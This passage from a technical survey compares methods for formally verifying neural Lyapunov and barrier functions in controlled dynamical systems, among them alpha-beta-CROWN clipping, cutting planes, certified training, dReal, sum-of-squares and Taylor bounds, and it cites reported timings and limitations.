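On lsnc, an earlier set of problems from the verification contest, complete clipping cut the number of boxes by 96 percent but the running time by only 27 percent. Each remaining box takes longer, and each problem takes only two to three seconds, so fixed overhead probably hides some of the speedup. On nn4sys, another contest benchmark, complete clipping halved the number of boxes but took 80 percent longer than no clipping. The team's claim, in the report by Kaulen and colleagues, that it more than halved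 the running time therefore fits the quadrotor results but not those on lsnc.

If the matching run times do identify the quadrotor task as the thin-band proof, clipping has been tested on a condition that contains a derivative, and the proof succeeded only with clipping. In that case, the 2.4 days reported for the proof already include relaxed clipping. Complete clipping offers a further gain of a factor of 2.7. Zhou and colleagues also verified a version of the quadrotor with a larger region of attraction. Only complete clipping finished within the three-day limit, taking 29 hours and about 1.5 billion boxes.

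### Cutting planes

Linear relaxations treat each neuron separately. Even if two ReLUs can never be active for the same input, their separate relaxations allow both to be partly active at once. A cutting plane is a linear inequality over several neurons that excludes such combinations without excluding any actual input. The verifier adds it to the bound through a multiplier, much as beta-CROWN does for a split.

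alpha-beta-CROWN has two methods of this kind. GCP-CROWN can take its cuts from a mixed-integer programming solver, while BICCOS derives them from branches that the verifier has already ruled out. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, BICCOS raised the number of verified properties on the oval22 benchmark from 20 to 25, out of at most 29. On a larger set of CIFAR-100 problems, the increase was only from 119 to 121. For one small MNIST classifier, the share of verified images rose from 71 to 76 percent, and the average time from 4.3 to 6.9 seconds. Adding clipping to BICCOS brought the first two counts to 27 and 131, so the methods partly complement each other.

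These gains come from ReLU classifiers. The only model in the comparison with other nonlinear operations, a vision transformer, has no result with cuts. This limits the relevance of the gains to Lyapunov functions, which usually have smooth activations and whose main difficulty is products. For a single product, the natural equivalent of a cut would be to use both McCormick planes at once, which an optimised mixture of the two already does. New cuts would have to link several products, or link a product with the slopes that feed it.

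### Certified training

All of these methods take the controller and $V$ as given, but networks can also be trained to be easier to verify. The usual approach searches for counterexamples and trains on them until the search finds no more. This can make $F$ positive at every state the search visits but leave the bounds far too loose, because the training does not use the bounds.

CT-BaB, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) present in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, trains on boxes instead of states:

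1. Divide the region into a coarse grid of boxes.
2. On each box, compute a guaranteed upper bound on the violation of the Lyapunov condition, and adjust the networks to lower it. This works because the bound is itself a differentiable function of the network weights.
3. After each pass through the data, split every box whose bound still allows a violation. Cut along the side that gives the two halves the lowest total loss.
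4. When training ends, hand the boxes to alpha-beta-CROWN as a starting point for the proof.

The loss also includes violations found by PGD, which speeds up early training. Another term keeps the sublevel set from shrinking to almost nothing. Without it, training could satisfy the condition trivially by making $V$ large nearly everywhere.

For the planar quadrotor, which has six state variables, verification took 49 seconds, compared with 1.1 hours for the networks of Yang and colleagues, and the region of attraction was 16 times larger. Most of the speedup came from the training, since the verifier took only 144 seconds even when it started from the undivided box. Loading the boxes from training made verification about three times faster. In a harder version with eight variables, the controller doesn't see the full state and has to estimate it. The proof took 0.8 hours with the loaded boxes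 and didn't finish in 12 hours without them.

| System | State variables | Boxes after training | Boxes visited in the proof | Time of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 2.3 million | 14,196 | 2.2 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 3.8 million | 17,940 | 2.7 s |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 19.0 million | 40.6 million | 16 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 29.0 million | 154 million | 49 s |
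| Planar quadrotor, estimated state | 8 | 20.4 million | 2.75 billion | 0.8 h |

The times exclude training, which took 1.5 hours for the planar quadrotor. By the end of training, 95.6 percent of the 29 million boxes needed no further splitting. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their training often takes longer than Yang and colleagues', though the total time was lower for the eight-variable system. The number of boxes still rises steeply with dimension. Shi and colleagues list the restriction to low-dimensional systems as a limitation of the method and suggest that splitting on internal activations during training might overcome it.

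All of these systems are in discrete time, so the condition contains no gradient. The method does not require discrete time, because training needs only a differentiable bound on the violation, and the extended graph can supply one for $\dot V$. But training could be much slower. The discrete-time quadrotor proof processed about 3 million boxes per second, roughly 250 times as many as the continuous-time proof with relaxed clipping, though some of that gap may come from different hardware and networks. If training slowed down by the same factor, the quadrotor's training time would rise from 1.5 hours to about 16 days.

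## Other ways to verify conditions that contain derivatives

If the bounds on $\dot V$ are still too loose after splitting and optimisation, another method may work better. The choice depends mainly on what the user can still change, because some methods work on any trained network while others require a particular architecture, polynomial functions or a discrete-time model.

### Interval solving with dReal

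dReal treats the derivative as one more formula. The user writes out $\nabla V \cdot f$ by the chain rule, and the solver searches for a state that violates the condition. It does this with interval arithmetic and branch and bound.

It also uses the formula to shrink boxes, much as clipping does. For the earlier system $\dot x = -x + x^3$ on $[0.5, 0.9]$, $\nabla V$ is positive, so a violation requires $x^3 \ge x$. Since $x$ is at least 0.5, $x^3$ must also be at least 0.5, so $x \ge 0.794$. But then $x^3$ must be at least 0.794, which is impossible because its largest value on the box is 0.729. This proves the condition without a split, whereas plain interval arithmetic needed three boxes.

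No algorithm can exactly decide every condition that contains functions such as tanh and sine, so dReal checks conditions on a bounded region with a tolerance $\delta$. If it proves a condition, the condition holds exactly, but it may also report a violation where the condition holds by a margin of at most $\delta$. For example, if $\dot V = -\lVert x\rVert^2$ and $\delta = 0.001$, dReal may report a violation at any state within about 0.032 of the equilibrium, although $V$ decreases there. Users therefore exclude a small ball around the equilibrium from the check.

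Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, add a separate proof for that ball. They identify the dynamics from data, train a controller and $V$, and use dReal outside a ball of radius $\sigma$. Inside it, they write the dynamics as $\dot z = Az + g(z)$, where $g$ contains everything beyond the linear part, and search for a quadratic function $z^\top P z$ whose derivative satisfies

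$$\frac{d}{dt}\, z^\top P z \;\le\; -\bigl(q - K\lVert z\rVert\bigr)\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

Here $q$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $-(A^\top P + PA)$, and $K$ comes from bounds on the second derivatives of the dynamics. The right-hand side is negative up to the radius $r = q/K$. If

$$\sigma < r\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(P)/\lambda_{\max}(P)},$$

where the $\lambda$s are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $P$, every trajectory that enters the ball converges to the equilibrium. The two-level criterion leaves exactly this step open, and the same argument would work with alpha-beta-CROWN outside the ball.

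However, the local step as carried out isn't a proof. Hu and colleagues estimate the second derivatives by their largest value at sampled points, which can miss the true maximum. They also sample only inside the ball, but a trajectory that enters the ball may leave it temporarily before converging. Interval bounds on the second derivatives over a larger ball would fix both problems.

dReal copes poorly with large networks and many variables. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, ran it on six systems. The largest for which it proved the decrease condition had three state variables, and only one run in four finished within an hour. dReal is still a good choice for a small network with two state variables. It also provides an independent check, since it shares neither code nor relaxations with alpha-beta-CROWN.

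### Linear bounds on the gradient of a barrier function

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, bound the gradient of a barrier network directly. Their recursion starts at the output and multiplies in one layer's Jacobian at a time. At each step, it bounds the activation slopes between two lines and averages the McCormick planes. This gives linear lower and upper bounds on each component of the gradient. Vertovec et al. replace the dynamics with a first-order Taylor expansion plus a guaranteed error interval, then use McCormick planes again to bound the product of the gradient and the dynamics.

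This recursion works only for feedforward networks and requires dynamics that are linear in the control input, whereas an extended graph can contain any supported operations. Vertovec and colleagues also bound each component before combining the results, which loses some of the cancellation between terms in different components that CROWN's backward pass allows.

In one respect, their bounds can be tighter. They enclose $\tanh'$ between two parallel lines with the slope of the chord. On $[0, 2]$ this gives

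$$0.861 - 0.465z \;\le\; \tanh'(z) \;\le\; 1.056 - 0.465z,$$

a gap of 0.195, compared with an average of 0.27 for the tangent choices of Li and colleagues. Anyone whose bounds are too loose could try these lines inside alpha-beta-CROWN without changing anything else.

They also divide the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) instead of boxes. A linear function on a simplex takes its minimum at one of the $n+1$ corners, so the final step remains easy. Simplices can also follow slanted boundaries more closely than boxes can. They cut a simplex across its longest edge if the bounds are inconclusive.

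The tests covered six systems with two to four state variables, all with tanh networks. On two problems with hidden layers of 64 and 64 neurons, the method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. The method also took 145 seconds to verify a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, on which dReal timed out. That network has about 66,000 parameters, 15 times as many as the smaller ones. The slowest proof took 36 minutes and 3 million regions, for a network with only 64 and 64 neurons. This was almost certainly the cart and pole, the only system with four state variables. As with Lyapunov functions, extra dimensions seem to slow verification more than extra neurons do. The tests ran on an old GPU with 6 GB of memory and did not include a comparison with alpha-beta-CROWN.

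The results for the two systems with a free control input, one of which is the cart and pole, need a further check. For an input $u$ between $-1$ and 1 that enters the condition as $vu$, the best choice of $u$ contributes $|v|$. The paper's formula is meant to bound this contribution from below, but it uses the lower bound on $v$ at both ends of the input range. If $v$ lies between $-3$ and 0, the formula gives 3, but the true contribution is 0 when $v = 0$. Using the upper bound on $v$ at the negative end of the input range fixes the error. If the code follows the printed formula, the results for these two systems are not proofs.

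*Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (2024), by Hanjiang Hu, Yujie Yang and others, uses symbolic bounds, which keep the state as a variable instead of reducing each derivative to an interval. Vertovec and colleagues class the method among those limited to ReLU networks, so it is not an option for barriers that use tanh or sigmoid.

### Exact conditions for ReLU barriers

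A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, and its gradient is constant on each. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) uses this to avoid relaxing the gradient. It finds the pieces that meet the boundary of the safe set, where the barrier function $b$ is zero, and solves a nonlinear program on each to check whether some allowed input keeps the system from leaving the set. It uses interval bounds and linear relaxations only to discard pieces that don't reach the boundary.

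Checking the inside of each piece isn't enough, as an example from the paper shows:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + u, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_1 + 5x_2, \qquad b(x) = 1 - |x_1| - |x_2|.$$

The set $b \ge 0$ is a diamond, and the input $u$ can take any value. Near the top corner, $(0, 1)$, a large input with the opposite sign to $x_1$ keeps $b$ from falling if $x_1 \ne 0$. At the corner, $\dot x_2 = 5$ for every input, so the system leaves the diamond. The gradient of $b$ doesn't exist there, so a check that covers only points where the gradient exists would miss the failure.

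The method therefore also checks the places where pieces meet, requiring an input that moves the state into one of the adjoining pieces without lowering $b$ below zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that their conditions hold exactly when the barrier function is valid, so a valid barrier never fails because of a loose relaxation. In practice, the check is exact only if the solver finds the global optimum of each nonlinear program, since a local solver could overlook a violation.

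The method doesn't require a fixed controller, which is useful when the barrier function will filter commands from several controllers. However, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. One of its test problems, an aerial vehicle avoiding an obstacle, has three state variables. The method suits small ReLU barriers for which a relaxation-based verifier keeps returning "unknown".

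### Sum-of-squares for polynomial systems

If $V$ and $f$ are polynomials, so is $\dot V$, and ordinary algebra gives it exactly. A sum-of-squares method then tries to write $-\dot V$ as a sum of squared polynomials, which can't be negative. To restrict the claim to a sublevel set, it adds a multiple of $c - V$. For $\dot x = x^3 - x$ and $V = x^2$, one such identity is

$$-\dot V = 2x^2\,(c - x^2) + 2(1-c)\,x^2.$$

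Wherever $x^2 \le c$, the first term is non-negative, and for $c < 1$ the second term is positive except at $x = 0$. This one-line argument proves the decrease on the whole sublevel set without dividing it into boxes or excluding its centre.

Semidefinite programming can search for such identities automatically. The amount of computation grows with the number of monomials instead of the number of boxes. If $V$ has degree 6 and the dynamics are cubic, $\dot V$ has degree 8, and the search involves a matrix with one row for each monomial of degree up to 4. The matrix has 15 rows for two variables, 210 for six and 1,820 for twelve. With twelve variables, it has 1.7 million unknown entries, which is already very demanding, but it grows much more slowly than a grid.

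The method works only with polynomials. Zhang and colleagues point out that it can't be applied directly to neural barriers, because their activation functions aren't polynomials. Replacing tanh with a polynomial would require a guaranteed bound on the error. The user also has to choose the degree, and even a small system may need a high one. Vertovec and colleagues cite a two-variable system that reportedly has no barrier function of this kind below degree 6. Failing to find an identity doesn't prove that a polynomial is negative somewhere, since some non-negative polynomials aren't sums of squares. The method is still worth trying first if the dynamics are polynomial and the controller doesn't have to be a neural network.

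### Taylor bounds for Lipschitz networks

Wei and colleagues make verification easier by restricting the network before training. They use a Lipschitz network, whose layers are built so that its output changes by at most $\gamma$ per unit change in input. This restriction also limits the network's higher derivatives. For one common construction with tanh activations and $L$ layers, the second derivatives have spectral norm at most $0.77\,\gamma^{3/2}(L-1)$ everywhere in the state space.

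With such limits, the verifier can evaluate a function $\Phi$ and its gradient at the centre $m$ of a box and bound the rest by Taylor's theorem. If $v$ contains the half-widths of the box and $H$ bounds the second derivatives,

$$\Phi(x) \;\le\; \Phi(m) + \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x_i}(m)\right| v_i + \tfrac12 H \lVert v\rVert^2.$$

In the double integrator example, $\dot V = -x_1^2 - x_2^2$. On the box from 0.4 to 0.6 in both variables, $\dot V$ is $-0.5$ at the centre, the gradient term adds 0.2 and the last term adds 0.02, so the upper bound is $-0.28$. The true maximum is $-0.32$, and relaxing the products with the equal mixture of McCormick planes gives a looser bound of $-0.20$. Taylor's theorem applies to $\dot V$ as a whole, so its bound doesn't treat the two factors of a product as independent.

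This example makes the method look better than it would for a trained network, because $H$ is exact here, while for a trained network it is a worst case over all states. Since $\dot V$ contains the gradient of $V$, the second derivatives of $\dot V$ involve the third derivatives of $V$, which Wei and colleagues also bound. Their controllers have kinks where the input reaches its limit, so the decrease condition needs a modified version of the bound.

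They trained four sets of networks for each system and verified them on a modern GPU. The table gives average times to verify the decrease condition with two-layer Lyapunov networks.

| System | Variables | dReal | alpha-beta-CROWN | Taylor bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 989 s, two of four runs | 4.4 s | 0.7 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | over 4 h | invalid numbers | 13 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | over 6 h | invalid numbers | 506 s |
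| SCARA robot arm | 8 | over 12 h | internal error | 9.5 h |

Only the pendulum allows a comparison of speed with alpha-beta-CROWN. The other entries in that column are software failures, so they aren't evidence of loose bounds, and Li and colleagues did verify a cart and pole with that program. Their 21 hours aren't comparable with the 13 seconds here, because the networks and regions differ. For example, the pendulum region that Wei and colleagues verified has an area of about 27, while Li and colleagues report 1,169 for a pendulum with a tighter torque limit. The excluded centre is also larger, about 1 percent of the region instead of 0.016 percent.

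The centre is larger partly because the proof allows for disturbances, such as an unknown torque of limited size. The proof guarantees that trajectories eventually enter a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium and stay there, but not that they converge to the equilibrium.

The tolerance works in the opposite direction from dReal's. The algorithm can return "success" after showing only that $\Phi \ge -\delta$, although the condition is $\Phi \ge 0$. This is harmless for the decrease condition if the required rate of decrease is greater than $\delta$ everywhere outside the excluded ball, but it could hide a real violation of the condition that $V$ is positive.

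These are the largest continuous-time proofs among the methods here, so this approach suits anyone who hasn't trained the network yet. It is less useful for an existing network, because the derivative bounds of unconstrained networks grow much faster with depth. Looser limits also take longer; doubling $\gamma$ raised the quadrotor's time from 293 to 506 seconds.

### Moving to discrete time

The discrete-time decrease condition needs no Jacobian. Yang and colleagues used this condition to verify controllers that don't have access to the full state. One receives only the angle of a pendulum, and another steers a planar quadrotor using six lidar distances. In both, a second network estimates the state, and the proof has to cover the estimation error as well as the state, which doubles the number of variables. Verification took 94 seconds for the pendulum and 8.9 hours for the quadrotor, which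 has eight variables in total. Certified training later made such proofs much faster.

Yang and colleagues also compared alpha-beta-CROWN with an older mixed-integer programming verifier on the same trained networks. The times were similar for two variables, but alpha-beta-CROWN took 129 seconds for the cart and pole, compared with 448 for the older verifier, and 217 seconds for a six-variable aircraft, compared with 1,935. The older verifier had skipped part of the box for the aircraft. To keep the timing fair, they used the same incomplete regions for both verifiers, so neither aircraft time is for a complete proof.

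The drawback is that the proof concerns the discretised model. Suppose that the model takes steps of length $h$ by Euler's method, $x_{t+1} = x_t + h f(x_t)$. If $M$ bounds the second time derivative of the state, the true state after one step is within $Mh^2/2$ of the model's prediction. If $V$ changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance, then

$$V_{\text{next}} \;\le\; (1-\kappa)V + \tfrac12 C M h^2.$$

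This guarantees a decrease only while $V > CMh^2/(2\kappa)$. With $C = 1$ and $M = 10$, that threshold is 0.25 for $h = \kappa = 0.05$ and 0.05 for $h = \kappa = 0.01$. A second bound has to cover the time between steps. If the speed never exceeds $S$, the state can move up to $Sh$ from its last sampled position, so it could briefly leave the box and $V$ could rise by up to $CSh$.

Smaller steps improve both bounds but make verification harder, because the change in $V$ per step shrinks with $h$ while the relaxation errors of the two copies of $V$ may not.

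There is a useful exception if $V$ is differentiable and convex, such as the quadratic functions that Yang and colleagues offer as an alternative to a neural $V$. A convex function lies above its tangents, so

$$\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x) \;\le\; \frac{V(x + hf(x)) - V(x)}{h} \;\le\; -\frac{\kappa}{h}\,V(x).$$

The discrete-time proof then implies the continuous-time condition at every state it covers, with no error term. The requirement that the next state stays in the box also carries over to continuous time, because it prevents $f$ from pointing outward on a face of the box. This works only for Euler steps and a controller that updates continuously. Verifying a digital controller that holds its output between steps still requires the bounds above.

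Discrete time is the natural choice when the controller runs in steps and the model describes those steps accurately. Using it to verify a continuous-time claim with a general neural $V$ avoids the Jacobian, but the user has to supply an error analysis instead.

### The methods compared

| Method | Treatment of the derivative | Guarantee | Reported case | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dReal | Intervals on the written-out formula | Exact if it finds no violation | 3 variables, one run in four | Small networks, independent checks |
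| Linear gradient bounds | Linear bounds on each component | Sound, given the corrected input bound | 128-256-128 neurons in 145 s | Barriers with smooth activations |
| Exact ReLU conditions | Constant on each linear piece | Exact with global optimisation | 3 variables | Small ReLU barriers |
| Sum-of-squares | Exact polynomial | Algebraic proof on the whole set | 2 variables, degree 6 or more | Polynomial systems |
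| Taylor bounds | Value at the centre plus a remainder | Ends near the equilibrium despite disturbances | 8 variables in 9.5 h | Networks not yet trained |
| Discrete time | None needed | Covers the discrete model only | 8 variables in 8.9 h | Controllers that run in steps |
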